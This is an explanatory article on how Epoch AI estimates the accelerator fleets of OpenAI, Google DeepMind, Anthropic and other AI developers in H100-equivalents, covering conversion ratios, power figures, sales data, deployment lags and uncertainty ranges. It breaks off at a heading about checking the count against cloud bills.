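# Estimates of frontier AI developers' chip fleets in H100-equivalents

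## What an H100-equivalent is, and what counts as a company's fleet

Companies that build AI models train and run them on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that such models need. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units). Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. The largest developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX acquired in 2026 and which is now called SpaceXAI. They rarely say how many accelerators they can use, so outsiders estimate the number from power figures, company accounts, chip sales, cloud bills and satellite images. Because the chips differ so much in speed, the estimators usually convert their counts to the equivalent number of H100s, GPUs that Nvidia began selling in 2022.

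Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, publishes a detailed set of such estimates in its data explorer, *AI Chip Users* (2026). *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains the models behind the explorer, gives central estimates for the end of 2025 ranging from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million for OpenAI.

People count accelerators because the size of a developer's fleet limits what it can do. With more chips, a developer can train a larger model or run more experiments while developing one, and can then run more copies of the finished model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it uses the same pool of chips as research. Supply forecasts also start from such counts. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, for example, Epoch AI takes the world's stock of two recent Nvidia GPUs at the end of 2025, 1.9 million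 GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, and imagines all of them serving a single open model, Kimi K2.6.

### The formula, and what it gives for particular chips

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a ratio of two data-sheet numbers, multiplied by a count:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The 1,979 trillion figure is the H100's rating. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip handles. Longer formats are more precise but take more storage and computation, and Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* notes that developers have been moving to shorter ones. "Peak" means the theoretical maximum speed, which no chip sustains in real work. "Dense" means the rating excludes the speedup that some chips get by skipping zeros. Vendors often advertise the higher speed that includes it, so using the advertised number can double the estimate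 of a fleet's size by mistake.

Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion such operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 0.66, so a million Trainium2 chips equal about 656,000 H100e. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 equals 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion explorer about who owns the world's accelerators, gives a ratio of about 2.3 for Google's TPUv7.

Epoch AI rates a chip by its 16-bit speed only if the chip has no 8-bit arithmetic. The A100, the H100's predecessor, lacks the H100's 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, but it has an 8-bit integer format, INT8. The rule accepts either, so Epoch uses the A100's 8-bit speed. The sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* therefore convert 147,645 A100s into 46,554 H100e, or 0.32 each. Using the A100's 16-bit speed would halve that to about 0.16.

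The table below gives the ratios that Epoch AI's figures and sales data imply for chips in the large fleets. The last column is calculated by division.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 669,000 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 504,000 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 317,000 |
| TPU v5p | Google | 0.46 | 216,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 | 152,000 |
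| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 130,000 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 108,000 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 76,000 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 | 43,000 |
| GB200 and GB300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 40,000 |

A common unit is needed because chips differ so much in computing power. In a press release, "100,000 GPUs" could mean 15,000 H100e if the chips were H20s (a model that Nvidia designed around US export controls on China), or 253,000 if they were GB200s. Estimators also revise the conversion ratios slightly. The January 2026 sales data still list Trainium2 at 0.674, about 3% above the current figure.

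### Whose chips are they?

Nvidia records the sale of a GPU when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that only assembles servers. Suppose the finished server then goes to Microsoft. The GPU is now part of Microsoft's owned fleet, even before it is installed. It starts running some weeks or months later, and the time since the recorded sale is the deployment lag. If Microsoft then rents the GPU to OpenAI, it stays in Microsoft's owned fleet and also joins OpenAI's available fleet, meaning the running accelerators that a developer can use for research, training and inference. An available GPU can still be idle. Epoch AI estimates the size of the available fleet and does not model how much of it is in use.

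Most confusion about who has the most chips comes from mixing up these stages. OpenAI rents nearly all the chips it uses, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Counting only the chips it owns would put its fleet near zero, but Epoch AI's central estimate of the fleet available to it at the end of 2025 is about 1.7 million H100e.

Google, by contrast, owned about 5 million H100e at the same date, of which about 3.4 million were running. Many of those served Google's cloud customers or products such as search and advertising, leaving about 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's leading models. Google as a whole therefore had almost three times as many chips as OpenAI, but DeepMind probably had about as many as OpenAI or slightly fewer.

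Owned and available fleets cannot be added together because some chips would be counted twice. For example, the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google are in both Google's owned fleet and Anthropic's available fleet. Epoch AI excludes such chips from DeepMind's total, so the available fleets do not overlap with one another in this way. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, crediting chips to a company even where outside investors or the data centre's builder own part of them, as at some of xAI's sites.

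Some chips run a developer's models but are not controlled by the developer. For example, businesses can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, or Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's. Epoch AI decides whether to count these chips based on who pays for them and who books the revenue. It includes them for Anthropic, which pays for the chips and books all of the revenue. It tries to exclude them for OpenAI, which before 2026 did not pay for the chips and booked only 20% of the revenue from the Microsoft service. This choice could change either company's total by 10% to 25%.

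An accounting convention is arguably an odd way to settle a question about computing power, since Anthropic may have no more ability than OpenAI to switch a partner's inference chips to research. Estimates of how large a model each company could train should probably exclude this hardware for both, while estimates of how heavily people use their models should include it for both. The boundary is even less clear within Google and Meta, where Epoch counts chips used for frontier models and basic AI research but excludes those used for choosing advertisements. Epoch acknowledges that these uses are hard to separate cleanly.

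### From gigawatts to chips

Developers talk about electrical power more readily than about chips, so estimates often start from a figure in gigawatts. The resulting chip count depends heavily on what that figure covers.

A chip's design power is roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period, which is 700 watts for an H100. The chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and Nvidia's standard server draws a total of 1,275 watts per H100. Epoch AI adds 14%, its median estimate for computing equipment outside the server, to get 1,453 watts. This is the IT power, the peak draw of all the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and other losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which Epoch AI puts between 1.1 and 1.7. At a PUE of 1.3, each H100 would account for almost 1,900 watts at the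 site's grid connection. Epoch AI also offers a rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice the design power of its chips. That looks low for the H100, since the IT power alone is about twice the design power.

An example with invented round numbers illustrates the effect. A company announces "one gigawatt". Each of its chips is worth 2 H100e and has a design power of 1,000 watts and an IT power of 1,600 watts. The building has a PUE of 1.25, so each chip needs 2,000 watts of facility power.

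| What the gigawatt refers to | Watts per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design power | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| IT power | 1,600 | 625,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Facility power | 2,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The announcement fits all three rows, and the highest count is double the lowest.

Even when everyone agrees that a gigawatt figure refers to IT power, it does not determine the number of H100e, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. On Epoch's figures, a gigawatt supports about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, about 750,000 if they are Trainium2s, and about 1.2 million if they are GB200s, which need 2,090 watts each but count as 2.53 H100e. An estimator who starts from power therefore has to work out which chips the developer has, usually from what vendors were selling in the months before.

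### How a simulation produces a range

Nearly every input so far is uncertain: the power figure, what it measures, the mix of chips, and the share that belongs to the lab. Epoch accounts for this with Monte Carlo simulation.

Suppose a developer's IT power is most likely around 1 gigawatt, with a 90% chance of lying between 0.8 and 1.25, and its mix of chips yields around 1,000 H100e per megawatt, with a 90% chance of lying between 800 and 1,250. Suppose also that each input follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of ratios, which is the shape Epoch uses most. A computer draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies the two, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median, or middle result, is 1 million H100e. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile, about 0.73 million, to the 95th, about 1.37 million.

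Multiplying the two low ends would have given 0.64 million, and multiplying the two high ends 1.56 million. The simulated interval is narrower because both inputs are seldom extreme in the same direction. That holds only if their errors are unrelated. If whatever made the power figure too high also made the chips look too efficient, the interval would widen towards 0.64 to 1.56 million. The modeller has to decide whether the errors are linked, sometimes with little evidence. Epoch AI samples Google's Nvidia chips and its TPUs independently, calls this a simplification, and points out that the errors might be linked in either direction.

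OpenAI published its capacity in gigawatts without saying whether it meant IT power or facility power, so the simulation treats the figure as IT power in 90% of runs and as facility power in the other 10%.

The estimated ranges tend to be lopsided. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, the median is 1.58 million H100e and the 90% interval runs from 1.01 million to 2.55 million, which is much further above the median than below it. The skew comes from multiplying several uncertain factors together, since overshooting by a factor of 1.6 changes the total by more chips than undershooting by the same factor. The 90% figure also assumes that the input ranges are right. Epoch says its estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's chips involves a good deal of guesswork. If the true share lies outside the range Epoch used, the true fleet may lie outside the interval too, and extra runs would not reveal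 this.

Overlapping intervals are easy to misread because, as Epoch AI explains, the companies' estimates depend on the same uncertain total. For example, if Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million H100e, and company A holds exactly 20% of them and company B exactly 15%, then A's range is 1.6 to 2.4 million and B's is 1.2 to 1.8 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more than B whatever the total is.

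### What peak arithmetic leaves out

The H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can multiply and add. For inference that is often not what holds the chip back.

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parts of the model in use from memory. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an example. A server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs can in theory read 64 terabytes per second from its memory, and the open model GLM-5, stored in a 4-bit format, requires reading about 21 gigabytes per token. This limits the server to about 3,047 tokens per second for a single user, unless the operator uses methods that guess several tokens at once. Doubling the GPUs' arithmetic speed would double their H100e but would not raise this limit.

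Serving many users together helps because one fetch of the model can serve all of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, and an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools) builds up a very long conversation. Links between chips also matter, because a model too large for one chip has to be spread over several, which then exchange partial results for every token they produce.

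The unit doesn't capture any of this. The H100 and the H200 both count as 1.00, although the H200 has more memory and reads it faster. The mismatch can be much larger. Nvidia, quoting results from a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 57.5 agents running at once per GB300 against 1.4 per H200. That is about 41 times as many, but a GB300 counts as only 2.5 H200s in H100e. Nvidia has an interest in selling the newer chip, and the comparison is for one service target, so 41 is not a reliable general conversion rate. Still, it would have to be about 16 times too high for 2.5 to be right.

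Epoch's own answer is the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced on 9 November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Such an index is hard to build mainly because a chip has no single inference speed. The more requests it handles at once, the more tokens it produces in total and the longer each user waits. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) illustrates this with results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. The system produced about 49,000 tokens per second in total, or 32 per user, when it ran 1,536 requests at once, and about 800 in total, or 161 per user, when it ran only five.

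The index handles this by using a fixed workload, the kind that agents generate. It models how much of that workload each chip could serve and gives the result in GB300-equivalents, so that the reference chip is a current one.

According to Nexithon Technologies, the index puts a GB300 at roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, while comparing 8-bit arithmetic alone gives 2.5 times. The score also depends on how the GPUs are linked. Blackwell Ultra GPUs score about 1.9 times as high when linked in groups of 72 (the GB300 NVL72) as in groups of eight (the B300 HGX).

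Equal H100e totals are poor evidence that two companies have equal ability to serve users, and they overstate the relative capacity of the company with older chips. A developer with a million H100s and one with 400,000 GB300s in large linked groups both have about 1 million H100e, but the second could serve about ten times as much of the agent work modeled in the index. The choice of unit also affects trends. Li (2026) calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

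Epoch AI still states developers' fleets in H100e by default. This is reasonable because an H100e total requires only the type and number of chips, and the evidence about fleets is mostly too coarse for anything finer. Nvidia's financial reports lump the H100 and H200 together, so Epoch has to model the split between them before it can estimate how much memory bandwidth Nvidia has shipped. Applying the index to a developer would also require knowing how its GPUs are linked, which outsiders can seldom tell from a power figure or a cloud bill.

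The index also measures only inference, and only for a particular workload. Shorter conversations, or users willing to wait longer for responses, would change the ratios between chips. On Epoch AI's reading of the reported figures, research and training took about half of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 and most of Anthropic's. Training processes large batches of text at a time, so its speed depends more on how fast a chip does arithmetic, and a rating by 8-bit speed is considerably more accurate for that part of the fleet.

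## From chip sales to owners: how many accelerators exist and who bought them

Companies that sell accelerators publish much more about their business than the developers that use them do. Epoch AI therefore estimates the world's stock from data on the sellers, then divides it among the buyers. It estimates that chip designers had sold or delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that five US companies owned 71% of the total.

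### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Sales explorer describes the basic calculation. Epoch takes a company's revenue from AI chips in a quarter, splits it among the chip models the company was shipping, and divides each part by that model's average price. This gives the number of chips of each model, which Epoch converts to H100e.

For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 from Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. Epoch estimates that a GB200 costs $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. At $37,000, that revenue corresponds to about 300,000 GPUs, or 750,000 H100e. The uncertainty in price alone gives a range of about 660,000 to 840,000 H100e.

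Price is the weakest input to the Nvidia estimate. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware separately from networking, and its comments to investors give a fair idea of which chips were selling. But it seldom publishes prices, and some of its revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more than the GPUs inside them. Epoch widens its price ranges to allow for this.

Nvidia has also released totals that Epoch can check its model against. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide showing that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October. The slide counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million GPUs. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is about 7% below Huang's figures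 when both are converted to H100e.

The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), fixing a bug in the price data pushed the Hopper count above Huang's number, and Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back down. The Blackwell comparison is a fairer test, and the model's count for Blackwell is about 15% low. Epoch suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell prices too high.

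Epoch has to estimate TPU numbers from a supplier's accounts. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from the manufacturer. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, about 65% of it from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips. Epoch attributes roughly 90% of the accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion, to Google.

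Google doesn't publish what it pays per TPU either, so Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Epoch puts Broadcom's margin at 50% to 65%. The median price is $12,000 for a TPUv7 and $4,100 for the smaller v6e. Because these prices differ so much, Epoch also has to estimate how many of each type Broadcom was delivering, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so. In January 2026, Epoch accepted the experts' advice that production shifts between TPU generations faster than it had assumed, and it lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their combined computing power rose by 36%.

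Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to interpret. Google owned all the TPUs that Epoch counted through 2025. But Broadcom is now increasing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

AMD usually reports one revenue figure for its data centre business, which sells ordinary server processors as well as Instinct accelerators, but it said that Instinct sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024. If every chip sold was an MI300X at about $12,000 each, that would be around 420,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e. Epoch is less sure about 2025, and estimates that Instinct made up between 25% and 40% of AMD's data centre revenue in the second quarter.

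Epoch bases its count of Amazon's Trainium chips mainly on the company's statement to investors in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Those chips equal about 920,000 H100e. Epoch had previously estimated about 2.5 million chips from satellite images of two Amazon data centre campuses and estimates of their share of all Trainium2s. Switching to Amazon's number lowered the estimate by more than 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch's central estimate of SpaceXAI's entire available fleet.

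Epoch relies on outside estimates for Huawei. For 2025, these range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch chooses a figure near the upper end, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail.

Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales that uses the same unit, gives the following figures for the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | Main evidence behind Epoch's count | H100e shipped, Q4 2025 |
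|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own reported revenue | 2,960,000 |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue | 976,000 |
| AMD | Estimated share of its data centre revenue | 226,000 |
| Amazon | Its statement about Trainium2 | 221,000 |
| Huawei | Outside estimates | 132,000 |

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the 4.5 million H100e in the table. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, so the world total should be more reliable than the counts for the smaller chip designers.

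### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* later gave a total of about 20 million for the end of 2025. Much of the increase probably comes from one more quarter of sales, since the Nvidia revenue data originally ended in October 2025.

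The stock is much larger now. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales continued to grow at that pace from 4.5 million H100e a quarter in late 2025, cumulative sales would have reached roughly 33 million H100e by the end of June 2026 and 42 million by the end of September.

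A news report from August implies an even higher total. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, wrote that the more than 60 large data centres Epoch was tracking in July represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a world total of about 44 million H100e. That looks too high for chips already running in July, perhaps because the 12 million includes data centres still under construction.

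### Dividing the chips among their buyers

Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign to owners, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through firms that assemble servers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the AI Chip Owners explorer starts from what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers. Nvidia said its five largest customers accounted for slightly over 50% of data centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch takes these to be Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

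In several earlier quarters, Nvidia reported almost the same percentage for "large cloud service providers". Epoch assumes this group excluded Meta, which had no cloud business. Adding Meta brings the five companies' earlier share of Nvidia's sales to about 60%, so their share seems to have fallen in the most recent quarter, even though the percentage Nvidia reported stayed near one half.

Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split the total among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia estimated the number of GPUs each company bought in 2024 and found a similar pattern, with Microsoft's 485,000 more than double Meta's 224,000. Epoch combines the two sets of estimates and converts them to shares of data centre revenue, which made up about 88% of Nvidia's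 total. The resulting shares are about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

These estimates end just before 2025, when Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024. Epoch uses capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment, to extend them. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's capital spending. Epoch considers that unlikely during an AI building boom, so it raises Meta's share of that revenue to about 13%.

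Oracle's capital spending was about $35 billion over the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's in 2025. Oracle leases its data centres and spends most of the money on equipment, so Epoch estimates its share of Nvidia's AI chip sales at 7% to 8%. Epoch keeps Microsoft's share at 21% and raises Amazon's and Google's to about 9% each. Capital spending is a poor check on the Amazon and Google estimates, because both companies also pay for data centres that hold chips they designed themselves, and Amazon builds warehouses as well.

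Shares of revenue slightly understate the largest buyers' shares of chips, because those buyers get discounts. Suppose buyers with a share *h* of the market (measured in chips) pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else. Each dollar then buys them (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips, and Epoch adjusts its counts to account for this.

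The other designers' chips are easier to assign to owners. Epoch assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. It assigns most of AMD's accelerators to Meta and Microsoft, based on Omdia's estimates for 2024, although it has little evidence that the split stayed the same in 2025.

Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five own about 60% of Nvidia's chips, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums raise their share of the total.

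Some of the rise since early 2024 may come from gaps in the data. Epoch's counts begin in 2023 for TPUs and in 2024 for Amazon's chips, so its total for early 2024 leaves out older chips that Google and Amazon already owned. Including them would raise the 63% somewhat.

### Who owns the rest

Outside the five hyperscalers, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. xAI owned about 550,000 H100e, or close to 3%, based on Epoch's estimates of the company's data centres.

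CoreWeave, with around 4%, is the best documented of the remaining owners because it publishes its power capacity every quarter. It had 850 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 781,000 H100e. Adding chips that were probably waiting to be installed brings the total to 852,000. As a check, Epoch multiplied its estimate of the number of running GPUs by typical rental prices, assuming customers used 80% of the capacity. This implied revenue of $4.9 billion for 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

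That leaves about 17% of the world's stock that Epoch can't confidently divide among owners. Much of it probably belongs to other "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists scientific institutions, such as the US national laboratories, and businesses that run their own models. Another group is "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects backed by non-US governments. These made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but private companies own most of them, so they overlap with the neoclouds.

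Epoch calculates this "Other" category by subtraction, so mistakes elsewhere can end up in it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the owners explorer reports that in April 2026 Epoch found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had added about 1 million H100e to "Other" and to the world total.

### From sale to first use

Epoch AI assumes that chips are usually first used between half a quarter and two quarters after their recorded sale, with a median deployment lag of about one quarter. If the lag is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then.

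The faster a fleet grows, the more a deployment lag reduces the share of its chips that are running. If a company's stock multiplies by *g* each year and every chip takes *L* quarters to deploy, the fraction running is 1 ÷ *g*^(*L*/4). For a company that triples its stock in a year, a lag of half a quarter leaves 87% of its chips running, a lag of one quarter leaves 76%, and a lag of two quarters leaves 58%. Epoch's central estimates of the share running at the end of 2025 are 69% for Google and 74% for Meta.

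There is little direct evidence about the lag between the delivery of chips and their use, and the best of it comes from CoreWeave. In early 2025 the company told investors that installation took about three months from delivery to first revenue. This is consistent with the timing of its Blackwell launch, since Nvidia first booked substantial Blackwell sales in the last quarter of 2024 and CoreWeave made Blackwell-based GB200 systems generally available in February 2025.

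CoreWeave reported much faster deployment by the end of 2025, saying it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwell GPUs within weeks of gaining access to the data centres. Epoch therefore shortens its estimate of CoreWeave's lag from one quarter in the first half of the year to 0.4 quarters, about five weeks, in the fourth quarter. Epoch also argues that a longer lag would have been too expensive. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts that quarter, enough for roughly 125,000 Blackwells. At $35,000 each, buying them all a full quarter early would have tied up more than $4 billion in idle hardware.

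However, CoreWeave counts its "weeks" from the day it could enter the building. The lag is longer if the chips arrive before the building is ready, and CoreWeave had reported delays in the previous quarter. CoreWeave also earns nearly all its money from renting out GPUs, so it has more reason to hurry than most owners. Epoch's wider range of half a quarter to two quarters therefore seems sensible for the hyperscalers.

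Delays can also affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating in GB200 racks reportedly held up many installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers. An unusually small share of the chips sold was therefore running in the first half of that year. Epoch knows of no similar problem with the GB300.

Epoch doubts that a large backlog could build up unnoticed for long. Customers who can't install their chips will eventually stop ordering more, so strong sales in one period suggest that buyers deployed most of what they had bought before. This is reasonable, but it can't yet be checked against later sales for the latest quarters' purchases, which make up a large part of a fast-growing fleet. Epoch also acknowledges that buyers may stockpile for a while to secure future supply.

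Applying the same lag to every chip introduces a separate error, which makes the running fleet look too small. Epoch gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and owners install the rest almost immediately. If total sales grew from 3 million to 9 million H100e over that year, a modeller who applied the typical lag of one year to all chips would conclude that 3 million are running. In fact 5 million are running, made up of the older 3 million and a third of the 6 million sold since. Using the average lag of eight months gives 4.3 million if total sales grew at a constant percentage rate, which is still too low. A single lag doesn't account for the fact that the chips owners install quickly come disproportionately from the latest and largest batches.

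### What the count leaves out

Epoch counts only chips from the largest designers, which leaves out those from Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA accelerators, but most of them are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. Intel forecast 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, each equivalent to about one H100, but wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year. Epoch also leaves out chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available only in December 2025.

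Epoch thinks the chip designers it doesn't cover account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It bases this partly on supplies of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which AI chips need, and partly on the judgement that a designer as large as AMD would have attracted more attention. The second reason is weaker for chips that a company makes for its own use, since there are no outside customers to report them.

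Unsold stock is also missing. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales.

Epoch doesn't subtract failed or scrapped chips, which inflates its total. The effect was probably small at the end of 2025. Nvidia's computing revenue for the financial year ending in January 2023 was about $11.3 billion. If all of it came from A100s at around $12,000 each, Nvidia sold about 900,000 of them, equal to only 300,000 H100e. Scrapping all of them would have reduced the world total by about 1.5%. Retiring the millions of H100s that Nvidia sold in 2023 and 2024 will have a larger effect. Epoch puts a typical chip's life at three to six years, so owners could begin retiring those H100s in 2026.

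## OpenAI: a chip count inferred from electrical power

OpenAI rents nearly all its accelerators, so estimates of who bought the world's chips do little to show how many it can use. But OpenAI has published its total capacity for three consecutive years, which no other large developer has done. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure was still an estimate.

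Friar gave these rounded numbers to support an argument that OpenAI's revenue rises in step with its compute. Her figure of 9.5-fold growth over two years is exactly 1.9 divided by 0.2, so it probably comes from the rounded numbers too. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart and found that their heights also match the rounded numbers. The rounding adds little uncertainty for 2025 but a lot for 2023, when 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

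### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

Epoch makes three adjustments to the 1,900 megawatts before converting them to chips.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power that OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| IT power or facility power? | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
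| Fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The third row has a long lower tail because, in 10% of runs, the simulation treats 1.9 gigawatts as facility power and divides it by a PUE of around 1.4. About half of those runs, or 5% of the total, come out below 0.73, and these set the lower end of the interval.

Epoch favours IT power because technology companies usually quote it, and because the other reading gives a surprisingly low count of just over 1 million H100e. OpenAI's August announcement of a large lease in Ohio also supports this choice, since it gave the size in "gigawatts-IT" (OpenAI, 2026). That doesn't prove what Friar meant in January, but 10% seems a reasonable allowance for the other reading.

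Epoch must then work out which chips the power feeds. It treats the 2025 fleet as entirely Nvidia's. OpenAI had made deals for AMD's accelerators, Amazon's Trainium and a custom chip from Broadcom, but Epoch assumes none of them reached significant scale that year.

The estimate also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as the chips Nvidia was selling, after allowing for the deployment lag. This is because OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, typically for five years, so chips that join the fleet stay in it. Growth then has to come mainly from hardware that cloud companies have recently bought. In 2024, for example, those companies were buying mostly H100s and H200s. Epoch leaves out the models that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

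Epoch illustrates the method with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and a million A100s, which need 1,000 watts each. The H100s account for 60% of the total power these chips need, so Epoch would attribute 60 of OpenAI's 100 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s. That comes to 40,000 of each chip, or about 53,000 H100e.

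With the real sales figures, the fleet at the end of 2025 averages about 890 H100e per megawatt. The chips OpenAI added in different years are far from that average. The table below divides the change between Epoch's year-end estimates by the power OpenAI reported adding each year. The 2023 estimate of 103,000 H100e is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Period | Power added | H100e added | H100e per MW |
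|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | 281,000 | 700 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 1,359,000 | 1,050 |

By Epoch's power figures, a megawatt supports about 340 H100e if the chips are A100s, 690 if they are H100s and 1,200 if they are GB200s. The estimate therefore depends on the mix of chips. In the model, OpenAI uses both A100s and H100s in 2023, adds almost only H100s and H200s in 2024, and gives roughly two-thirds of its new power in 2025 to Blackwells.

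That last share is uncertain because it depends on the deployment lag, and a longer lag means fewer Blackwells were running by the end of 2025. According to Epoch, uncertainty about the lag alone could put the fleet's H100e per megawatt anywhere from 17% below to 16% above the central value.

OpenAI may also have received Blackwells sooner than Nvidia's average customer. Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to a new campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus at 255,000 H100e by the end of December, about 15% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI's fleet would have been just under 2 million H100e if all 1,300 megawatts it added in 2025 had gone to GB200s, and about 1.3 million if none had. Both figures fall inside Epoch's 90% interval.

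### Checking the count against the cloud bill

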